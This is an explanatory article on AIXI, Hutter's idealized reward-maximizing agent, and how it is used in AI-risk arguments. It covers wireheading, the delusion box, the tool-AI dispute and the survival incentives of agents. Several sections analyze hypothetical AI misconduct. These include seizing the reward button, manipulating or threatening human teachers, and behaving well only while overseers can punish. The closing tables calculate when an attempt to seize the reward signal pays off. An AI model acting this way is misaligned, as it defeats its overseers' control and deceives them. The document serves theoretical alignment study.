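# AIXI as a Model of Superintelligence in Arguments about AI Risk

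## What AIXI is and how it chooses

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about its surroundings from experience and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the theory's central probability distribution. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its definition fits on one line and specifies what the agent would do in every situation, except how it would break ties between equally good actions.

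AIXI's precise definition made it useful to people who worry about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every task. Some have argued from AIXI's equation that such a machine would seize control of its reward, gather power at human expense, or accidentally wreck its hardware. The LessWrong wiki, part of an online forum about AI and rationality, compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of introductory physics, which is unrealistic but which students must understand before they take on harder cases.

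### The loop of actions and percepts

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) illustrates this loop with a robot. The robot's actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

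The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and for most purposes the agent can be treated as identical to its policy.

AIXI maximizes the total reward from the current cycle, k, up to a final cycle, m, which is its horizon. It looks beyond the next reward because rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the environment might send +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. An agent that maximized only its next reward would play very badly, since almost no move earns anything.

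The difficulty for the agent is acting well without knowing its environment. If it knew the environment, it would face an ordinary planning problem. It could in principle list every possible future and pick the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2003) covers this case first in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and remarks that assuming a fully known environment makes everything trivial.

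### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each hypothesis is a program, written q, that reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each. One program might print the replies of a chess opponent. Another might simulate the physics of a planet and print what a camera on the surface would record. All such programs make up AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it assigns nonzero probability.

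The restriction to computable environments may be mild. Leike points out that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that no evidence suggests the physical universe is uncomputable. Chance does not need separate treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic programs.

Each program q starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1024 and an 11-bit program at half that. The weight equals the chance that a run of fair coin flips would spell out the program. These weights form the universal prior, which many writers call the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who devised it in the 1960s to predict sequences of symbols. Hutter extended it from an observer who only predicts to an agent who acts. The prior combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation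 that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for the simplest.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine U, the idealized computer that runs it. Switching machines changes lengths by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates between them, and Hutter treats the dependence as slight. Leike proved that it can matter a great deal, because AIXI misbehaves drastically under an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior.

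AIXI learns by discarding, after each percept, every program that would have produced a different output in response to the same actions. The remaining programs keep their original weights, and AIXI divides each weight by the sum of those weights to get a probability. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, in the special case where every hypothesis makes definite predictions. If two programs match the whole history but predict different future percepts, AIXI keeps both and gives the shorter one the higher probability.

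Elimination works very well for pure prediction, where the agent's actions change nothing. Solomonoff proved that the squared gap between the probabilities given by the universal prior and the true ones, summed over all time, has an expected value of at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source, plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the errors shrink toward zero.

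Acting is harder, and no comparable guarantee holds. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In one, choosing action 1 in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 forever, and choosing action 0 brings nothing forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. No agent can do well in both, and an agent that guesses wrong discovers its mistake only when it can no longer correct it.

### The equation

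In the notation of Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the simplest version of AIXI chooses its action in cycle k as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r stand for action, observation and reward, and the subscripts number the cycles. The cycles before k have already happened, so their values are fixed. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

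The last sum takes one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from cycle 1 to cycle m. It adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly those percepts in response to those actions. The sequence begins with the actual history, so programs that contradict the history contribute nothing. The sum measures how probable the future part of the sequence is, and the square bracket holds the total reward the agent would collect in that future.

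The operations to the left combine all these futures into a decision. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. The formula sums over every percept the environment might send on its turn, weighting each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest resulting value on the agent's turn. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over the replies of an environment that need not be an opponent. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action, which AIXI performs. AIXI then receives a real percept, the history grows by one cycle, and the whole calculation starts again.

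The weights in the formula do not add up to 1. Hutter does not divide them by their total because doing so would scale every action's value by the same factor and would not change the choice.

Hutter calls the horizon m the only nontrivial free choice left in the definition. The one-line version uses a fixed, large, finite lifetime. Leike instead uses a discount function, which gives later rewards less weight so that the total reward stays finite even if the agent never stops.

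### A worked example

Suppose the hypothesis class contained only two programs, both consistent with the agent's history so far. One is 3 bits long and the other is 5. The agent can take action A or action B, and the two programs predict different rewards for each action.

| Program | Weight | Probability | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

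The two weights add up to 5/32, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, the expected reward of A is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. The expected reward of B is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so AIXI picks B.

AIXI does so even though it assigns an 80% probability to getting nothing, because the less likely program predicts a reward five times as large. One more bit in the longer program would reverse the choice. If that program had 6 bits instead of 5, its probability would fall to 1/9, and the expected reward of B would drop to about 0.11, compared with 0.18 for A.

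Adding a second cycle with the same rewards shows why maximizing and averaging have to alternate. If AIXI tries B first and receives 0, the 5-bit program is ruled out, the 3-bit program has probability 1, and AIXI switches to A for a reward of 0.2. If B gives a reward of 1, the 3-bit program is ruled out instead and AIXI plays B again. The expected total is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.56. Starting with A and then adapting gives 0.52. Any plan that fixes both actions in advance does worse, and the best of them, B twice, gives 0.40. Because the formula maximizes over each action after the preceding percept, it accounts for the value of information without a separate instruction to explore.

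### Four features behind the risk arguments

Each percept includes a reward, the number r<sub>k</sub>, which arrives through the same channel as the camera image. The formula adds up these rewards regardless of what produced them. If a teacher presses a button to send a 1 after each good answer, a 1 caused by a short circuit in the button's wiring counts the same as a 1 from a press. Arguments about wireheading, in which an agent obtains reward by controlling the reward signal, start from this fact.

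AIXI's only goal is to maximize its expected total reward. The formula has no term for the teacher's intentions, human welfare or AIXI's own survival. AIXI would explore, cooperate or look after its hardware only where the hypotheses that still fit its observations imply that doing so raises the expected total. Hutter separated the reward from the rest of the input so that humans, as part of the environment, could dictate what is good and bad, but their wishes count toward the goal only through the numerical rewards they arrange to send.

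AIXI is uncomputable, so it is outside its own hypothesis class. Leike proves the uncomputability by contradiction. If some program computed AIXI's actions, a second program could run a copy of it and act as an adversarial environment. This environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions matched the copy's, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviated.

This environment is computable, so the universal prior gives it some positive weight w. An AIXI inside it earns no reward on its present course, so the value it expects from continuing (on a scale from 0 to 1) eventually falls below w. The adversarial program has predicted every percept correctly, so its probability is still at least w, and departing from that course would be worth at least w. AIXI must therefore depart, which means the first program did not compute AIXI's actions.

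There are degrees of uncomputability, and researchers have revised AIXI's place among them. Hutter described it in 2012 as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike showed that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, because establishing that two actions have exactly equal value is harder than finding the better one when they differ. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small fixed margin of the best is limit-computable.

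*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its hypothesis class. No program in the class can correctly simulate a world in which an exact AIXI is running.

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only policies that are at most l bits long and respond within t steps per cycle. Each policy estimates its own expected reward, and AIXItl keeps only those for which a proof of limited length shows that the estimate is never too high. In each cycle, it follows the remaining policy with the highest estimate. The computing time per cycle grows in proportion to t × 2<sup>l</sup>, so AIXItl cannot be implemented directly for anything beyond toy problems.

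AIXI is outside its environment. Hutter models the agent and the environment as separate machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot read or alter. Such an agent is called dualist, or Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. It interacts with the world only through actions and percepts, and its thinking happens outside that world. Wyeth and Hutter mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player.

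The picture of agent and environment as two separate machines is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, as Leike observes. It is often wrong for real-world agents, which are embedded, meaning that they are part of the world they reason about and that the world can read, damage or change them. A robot with a hammer, for example, could smash its own processor. AIXI's equation does not represent this possibility, which leads to the anvil problem, the objection that AIXI might destroy its own hardware. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, has the same limitation because it keeps the two-machine design.

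Hutter proposed AIXI as a standard of optimal behavior. In the 2000 paper, he presented it as a formal solution to the problem of AI, meaning a rigorous definition that specifies the solution uniquely, and named uncomputability as its major drawback. He later called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Hutter argued in 2003 that such a definition is worth having because unlimited computing power would not by itself solve AI. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state precisely.

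## What an uncomputable agent can and cannot show about real machines

Hutter valued AIXI as a definition. People who write about AI risk also use it to draw conclusions about machines that somebody might build, even though AIXI itself cannot be run. They have used it in four ways, and each needs different support.

### Four uses of AIXI in argument

Some writers treat AIXI as a limit that AI systems approach as they improve. Hutter presented it in 2012 as a complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent, which suggests that machines with more computing power and better algorithms would behave more like AIXI. This inference assumes that progress moves systems toward maximizing expected reward over a broad hypothesis class, rather than toward some other kind of competence. It also assumes that the behavior being predicted appears in agents near the limit, since exact AIXI can differ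 from agents very close to it, as it does in limit-computability.

A derivation about AIXI can also show that a danger follows from a precise specification. The conclusion is conditional on that specification, and says how an agent that maximizes a given quantity under given assumptions will act. If the derivation is correct, the conclusion holds whether or not anyone could build the agent. Applying it to a real machine requires checking that the machine satisfies the assumptions used in the derivation, which may be far fewer than those in the full definition of AIXI.

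A third use of AIXI is as a counterexample to the proposal that we rely on intelligence itself for safety, on the ground that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to act morally. AIXI's formula contains no goal except reward, so it contradicts this claim. Yudkowsky (2015) lists AIXI as a central example for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. But AIXI is uncomputable, so if the proposal covers only machines that somebody could build, a critic needs a computable agent as the counterexample.

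Finally, AIXI can show what a theory of agency leaves out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) takes AIXI as the baseline and asks what a theory of agents inside the world would have to add. This use is sound if the omission comes from the structure of the theory and if real agents need the missing part. The conclusion is about the theory, so it does not predict that any particular machine will fail. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) rejects Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of learning, as a foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, not because it is an uncomputable idealization.

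### Exploratory engineering

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of devices that known physical law permits but nobody can build yet. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) extended the term to AI in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. They criticized existing safety engineering because testing and formal verification both need a particular system to work on. Mathematical analysis can cover a whole class of agents before any of them exists.

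Muehlhauser and Hibbard had good precedents for using theoretical models like AIXI. Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that physics allows someone to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that models like AIXI might never lead to a useful design the way Feynman's and Turing's work did, so they also compare them with the theoretical models that Butler Lampson used in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem", the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson's models were useful because they exposed a problem that researchers then worked on.

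Muehlhauser and Hibbard use variants of AIXI that need only finite computation, because they rule out AIXI itself as a subject of exploratory engineering on the grounds that it is uncomputable. They say the results they report, including the finding that some agents of this type would wirehead, do not depend on infinite computing power. They chose these agents because such agents have to explore and learn a model of their world, as the two researchers expected future AI systems to do.

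The comparison with physics has a weak point. Physical law constrains every device, so Feynman could reason about storage without knowing how anyone would build it, but AIXI's equation constrains only agents that fit it. Even if exploratory engineering shows that a reward maximizer would behave badly, it cannot show whether engineers will build one.

### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

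Yudkowsky begins his case for the method, in the essay *Unbounded analysis*, with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 argument that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must have a person inside. Poe was right about that, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because a chess position, unlike a step in arithmetic, does not determine what comes next.

Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess showed Poe's mistake. A program can search the tree of all legal continuations, which is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish that search, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion only 47 years later, after several new ideas. But Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a chess program had to do. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about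 the problem, and faster hardware will not help.

He thinks AI alignment researchers are in Poe's position, since nobody can write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer. AIXI was a turning point for him because it was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power. Critics could therefore identify exactly where its behavior would differ from what people want, without guessing what its inventor meant.

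*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges several drawbacks of the method. Conceptual and factual errors are more likely to survive because nobody can run the program. A theorist can also assume away the hard part of a problem. For example, if the question is how an agent could trust a successor it designs, letting the agent simulate the successor exactly removes the question, but only by requiring the agent to be larger than anything it builds. A theorist can also put the difficulty into a term of the equation and never say how to compute that term. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign of both errors.

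### The dispute over tool AI

A 2012 exchange applied this reasoning to a concrete proposal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute. He accused it of neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool.

Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then performs that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Because the tool has no instruction to maximize anything in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users. He thought the tool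 should be the default picture of advanced AI, since nearly all software can run this way.

The underlying disagreement was about method. Karnofsky believed that complicated plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if a team launched a superintelligent agent relying on a proof that its goals were friendly, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the proof. The proof might contain an error, the formal definition of safety might be wrong, or the agent's model of the world might have a flaw that only showed later. With a tool, people could experiment as they went.

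Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the plan sounds safe because it is in English. Formalizing "describe the consequences to the user" gives something like "choose the statements that bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth", and a program that does this is already selecting its outputs for their effect on a person. With AIXI, by contrast, he argued that someone who reads Hutter's equations, and not just the surrounding prose, can see that it would try to control its reward channel. He added that Hutter had come to agree, although people dispute what Hutter conceded.

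Karnofsky then proposed using AIXI as a tool. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would have no code to carry it out. People would study the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and carry it out by other means. They would automate more only after many good results.

Yudkowsky's reply focused on AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs whose internal workings have no defined meaning. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human would recognize, so although AIXI can maximize any function of its percepts, nobody knows how to tell it to maximize something outside them. Its plans are sequences of motor outputs, so printing a plan in readable form is an unsolved problem.

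A program asked about a plan's effects must also choose which ones to mention, because every plan has countless effects. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that has no information that she values the music might describe the two plans identically.

Karnofsky granted these problems were hard but thought ordinary software had solved similar ones many times. He could not have made sense of a printout of Google Maps's calculations, but he could get what he needed from the map on the screen. Yudkowsky doubted the comparison would hold for more complex systems. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he expected the reasons for its predictions to be much harder to extract. Karnofsky suspected its developers had good interfaces for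 extracting them, and he wanted examples of existing software for which the tool approach had failed.

Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky's procedure for AIXI depends on steps nobody can specify. That does not refute tool AI in general, as Yudkowsky himself said. His point was that people should look much harder at an equation before assuming it does what they want, not that every system shares AIXI's difficulties. Karnofsky's point about feedback also stands, since Yudkowsky himself wrote that the classic weakness of unbounded analysis is the inability to run the code. No equation can settle whether developers would choose tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued on practical grounds that they would not, expecting AIs limited to pure computation to be less intelligent and less efficient than agents.

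### What survives approximation

Abram Demski, a coauthor of *Embedded Agency*, argues that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of reasoning with limited resources because it ignores logical uncertainty. AIXI is uncertain about which program is its environment, but it knows everything each program would print. A real machine can have a program's source code and still not know the output, just as a person who knows arithmetic may not know whether a 300-digit number is prime. AIXI therefore cannot show how a machine would ration its computing time or act on mathematical claims it had not checked.

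Cole Wyeth, Hutter's coauthor on embeddedness, accepts that this is probably true but replies that AIXI is still valuable as a limit. He doubts that the important properties of early superintelligences will depend on the particular method they use to cope with limited computing power, except possibly in machines that modify themselves. He is judging systems nobody has seen, and he agrees that their form is very hard to predict.

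Other critics make the stricter objection that a theorem about AIXI is not a theorem about any program that approximates it, so researchers must prove each result again for each approximation. For instance, Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors assumes that the true source is among the hypotheses, but an approximation may have left it out. Wyeth has called the objection a good point.

Many arguments about risk don't need a theorem this strong, because they only compare two plans. An approximation that misjudges the value of every plan by at most e will still choose the plan AIXI prefers whenever AIXI's values for the two differ by more than 2e. If AIXI values seizing the reward signal at 0.9 and honest work at 0.5, an approximation with an error of at most 0.1 rates the first at 0.8 or more and the second at 0.6 or less. Conclusions that rest on a large difference in expected reward can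 therefore hold even when the approximation is quite inaccurate.

Predictions that AIXI would tamper with its reward do not carry over to an approximation that never considers doing so. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention an approximation of AIXI that plays Pac-Man. It pursues reward as AIXI does, but nothing in the game lets it tamper with the score. A weak system has the same incentive as AIXI, but it tampers only when it can find and carry out a plan to do so.

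Conclusions about what AIXI cannot represent also apply to any approximation that keeps the same structure. AIXItl, for example, keeps the separation between agent and environment. An approximation that changes the structure needs its own analysis. Greater intelligence also does not always mean better performance. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite a result that in some environments able to alter an agent's memory, the simplest randomized agent can outperform the most intelligent deterministic one.

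Results that depend on the complete, infinite hypothesis class are the least likely to carry over to real machines. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under mostly plausible assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if utility has no upper limit. Short programs can produce numbers that grow much faster than the programs' weights shrink, so the weighted sum that defines expected utility does not converge. The theorem does not apply to an agent with a finite list of hypotheses and a finite payoff under each, because its sum is always finite.

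Predicting AIXI's specific actions is a problem even without approximating AIXI, because the actions depend on which universal machine defines program length. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the expected future reward does not fall too close to zero. Their machine gives a large weight to a world where a single departure from the policy ends all reward forever, so AIXI never departs and never learns that the real environment has no such penalty.

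Some universal Turing machines give AIXI a prior under which it keeps doing its assigned task as long as the task yields reward. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A claim that AIXI would seize its reward signal therefore needs an assumption about the prior.

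## Control of the reward signal and the delusion box

*Embedded Agency* gives one version of the argument that AIXI would seize its reward signal. In this version, AIXI's programmers press a button to reward AIXI when it does something they like, hoping that it will work out what they want and do it. AIXI could get some reward that way, but it could get more by taking control of the button, so it would apply its intelligence to doing that instead.

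AIXI could discover the better plan through its ordinary method of learning. Suppose one program in its hypothesis class gives a reward whenever the programmers approve, and another gives a reward whenever current flows through the wire behind the button. Both fit the history as long as only the programmers send current through the wire, but only the second would give a reward if AIXI bridged the contacts with a robot arm. If AIXI tried this and received a reward, it would discard the first program. It would run the test as soon as the reward it expected to gain from knowing the answer exceeded the reward it expected to lose by testing.

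The programmers might try to prevent this by punishing AIXI whenever it reached for the wire. Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* explains why punishment would be unreliable, using the example of people training AIXI to avoid a cliff. AIXI notices that their hands move toward the punishment button just before each punishment. It infers that it won't be punished when the room is empty, and when it gets the chance, it walks to the edge to check. Punishment teaches AIXI what the people with the button will do, but gives it no reason to avoid the cliff or the wire when they cannot act.

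Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version of the argument. They assume that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that in every situation the agent has a tampering action that makes the observed reward 1, while working on the task earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that always tampers gets the maximum reward at every step. Switching to the task for one step lowers its expected reward for that step by at least 1 − r, and it can't make up the loss later because its later rewards would already have been at the maximum.

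This proof does not depend on programs or universal priors, so it applies to any agent that maximizes its observed reward. But it assumes that tampering always works and that it never harms the agent. Hutter's doubts about reward control concern the second assumption.

### Hutter's reply

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005, pp. 238–239), Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He described this as a general problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. But being able to manipulate its teachers doesn't give an agent a reason to do so. AIXI's formula gives it a reason whenever its teachers control its reward, while a superior intelligence with another goal might not have that reason.

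Hutter then considered an AIXI that has no people to manipulate, for example because its reward serves to keep it alive. It might hack directly into its reward feedback, but he thought it would probably resist because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. In 2012, Hutter again answered "likely no" when considering whether AIXI would take drugs, reasoning that death would make its long-term reward small. But he referred readers to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which argues that such an agent would take control of its reward.

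Yudkowsky stated that Hutter had come to agree with him about AIXI. In print, Hutter accepted that AIXI might manipulate or threaten its teachers, but he doubted that it would hack its own reward.

His doubt is reasonable for some ways of hacking. Suppose a robot's reward equals its battery level, and the robot can lock the reading at 1. If it recharges honestly, it averages 0.7 a step for 1,000 steps, a total of 700. If it locks the reading and stops recharging, the battery runs out after 100 steps and the total is only 100. AIXI would reject that plan, but it would choose to lock the reading and keep recharging, which earns 1,000. AIXI's formula counts survival only as a means to reward, so the risk of death gives AIXI a reason to hack carefully, and to abstain only if every available hack is too dangerous.

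The comparison with drugs fails for a related reason. Drugs damage the user's body and judgment, but as Ring and Orseau point out, an agent that changes only its reward can still reason and receive information about the world. The robot could read its true battery level from another sensor while the reward stayed at 1.

Hutter's reply also requires AIXI to foresee that death would end its rewards. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes interpreting the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. The anvil problem concerns whether AIXI would estimate that chance correctly.

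### Two meanings of wireheading

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a bar to turn on the current. The rats pressed compulsively and neglected food. Applied to people, the word suggests addiction, a failure of self-control in which someone pursues a pleasure instead of things they care about more.

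AIXI's only goal is to maximize its total reward. Seizing its reward signal achieves that goal, so doing so is correct by the standard of AIXI's formula. Bensinger calls this exclusive concern with reward "preference solipsism", meaning that the agent's preferences concern only its own inputs. The designers made the mistake when they chose a number to stand for what they wanted.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) describes what AIXI lacks by explaining why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife. Because he values them now, he considers that future bad, even though his future self might not object. AIXI would judge the same future by the rewards it would receive there. Some safety designs from universal AI research try to give agents preferences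 like Hibbard's, about the world as they model it.

This distinction changes the effect of greater intelligence. A person who sees the consequences of addiction more clearly may be better at avoiding it, but an agent with AIXI's goal will find more ways to control its reward as it understands its circumstances better.

Controlling the signal also differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to turn in circles. The robot's reward signal works as designed, and its designers could fix the problem by choosing a better reward, but that would not stop an agent that can set its own reward signal.

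### The delusion box

Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as the LessWrong article *Delusion Box* notes. Ring and Orseau later formalized the idea and asked whether agents with other goals would do the same. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment and can replace anything the agent observes.

The agents in the model are variants of AIXI. Each has a utility function, which gives every history a score from 0 to 1, and a horizon function, which weights the scores at future steps. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected total weighted score. AIXI is the case in which the utility is the latest reward and the agent uses the universal prior.

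Every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the inner environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent does not know the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability P their arguments require.

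The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, this gives it an expected reward per step of at least P, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. Let r̄ be its average reward if the box exists and it does not use it. Leaving the box alone gives an expected reward per step of at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent can earn at most 1 per step in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄).

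That threshold is about 0.67 when honest work yields a reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 when it yields 0.9. The calculation uses the least favorable assumptions about the box, so an actual agent might start using it at a lower probability.

**The goal-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. A goal such as "see a finished bridge" depends only on observations, so the agent can satisfy it with false observations from the delusion box. Suppose the box takes 3 steps to produce them, building the bridge takes 10, and the agent assigns probability P to the box working. Using the box is worth at least P/8 and building is worth at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 1/128. This threshold falls as the real task gets longer.

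**The prediction-seeking agent** scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. To predict a complicated world well, it would have to learn how that world works, making errors along the way. It would make fewer errors learning that the world contains a delusion box than learning everything else about it. Once it believes the box exists, it can program the box to output an easy sequence, such as endless zeros, and predict it perfectly.

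**The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many environments as it can by some distant future step. It learns most from observations it did not expect. Inputs it writes for itself cannot help it distinguish between the many environments that contain a box, so it learns more by observing the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue that a version that already knows its true environment would not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

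Removing the reward signal does not solve the problem. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents receive no reward, but each can satisfy its utility function by changing its inputs. If a designer replaced AIXI's reward with a goal stated in terms of camera images, the agent could falsify the images instead.

Ring and Orseau called most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they did not have rigorous proofs. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes the same caveat and notes that the arguments are not specific to AIXI. The arguments also assume that the agent comes to believe the box exists. Leike and Hutter's result on bad priors suggests this may not happen, because an agent that expects a terrible penalty for experimenting may never find out that a box exists. In this first version of the model, using the box also has no drawback or risk, because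 the agents cannot die.

### Adding the risk of death

Ring and Orseau drop that last assumption in a second version, which moves the agent's code into the inner environment. The environment can read and rewrite the code, although an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs it. An agent "dies" when the environment replaces its code with something that no longer pursues the agent's utility. For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code remains in place and 0 otherwise.

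They then consider a simple case in which the reward-seeking agent's code can change only into a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0. While the original code remains, the best policy is to set the reward to 1 at every step. Once the simpleton takes over, the reward is always 0. The reward-seeking agent and the survival agent therefore have the same utility at each step and the same optimal policies. The agent can still see its surroundings, because in this case the box leaves the information part of its observations intact.

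Hutter had expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward, but in Ring and Orseau's model, the agent hacks its reward and then has only to survive. They argue for exact equivalence with a survival-seeking agent only in a special case, and only when the agent knows its environment, though they expect similar behavior more generally.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they have to falsify the observations that would warn them of danger. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Or it might pursue its goal without the box if that were less dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent has to accept prediction errors whenever it looks at the real world, even when looking would help it survive longer.

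The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it has to remain intelligent to keep learning. But staying intact does not by itself teach it anything, so it does not turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be best suited to artificial general intelligence. Their argument shows that it would remain interested in the real world. But its utility function gives no weight to people's welfare, so the argument does not show that they would be safe from its experiments.

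### When seizing the signal pays

An example shows how the length of an agent's future and its chance of success affect whether it should try to seize control of its reward signal. Suppose the agent would receive a reward of 0.9 per step for 100 steps of honest work, for a total of 90. It could instead use the first 5 steps, without reward, to try to seize the signal. With probability p, it succeeds and receives 1 per step for the remaining 95 steps. If it fails, it receives nothing more.

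The attempt has an expected reward of 95p, which exceeds the 90 from honest work when p is greater than about 0.947. Over 1,000 steps, honest work yields 900 and the attempt yields an expected 995p, so the threshold falls to about 0.905. The threshold approaches 0.9 as the horizon grows, because the 5 steps without reward make up a smaller share of the total steps. It never falls below 0.9, because an agent whose attempt fails loses all the reward it would have received from honest work.

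The consequences of failure matter more than the horizon. If the agent can return to its intended task after a failed attempt, it risks only the 4.5 in reward it would have earned during the 5 steps without reward. The table compares the two cases.

| Steps | Honest total | Total after a successful seizure | Required p if failure ends all reward | Required p if the agent can resume work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
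| 50 | 45 | 45 | Never better | Never better |
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 0.947 | 0.474 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 995 | 0.905 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,995 | 0.900 | 0.005 |

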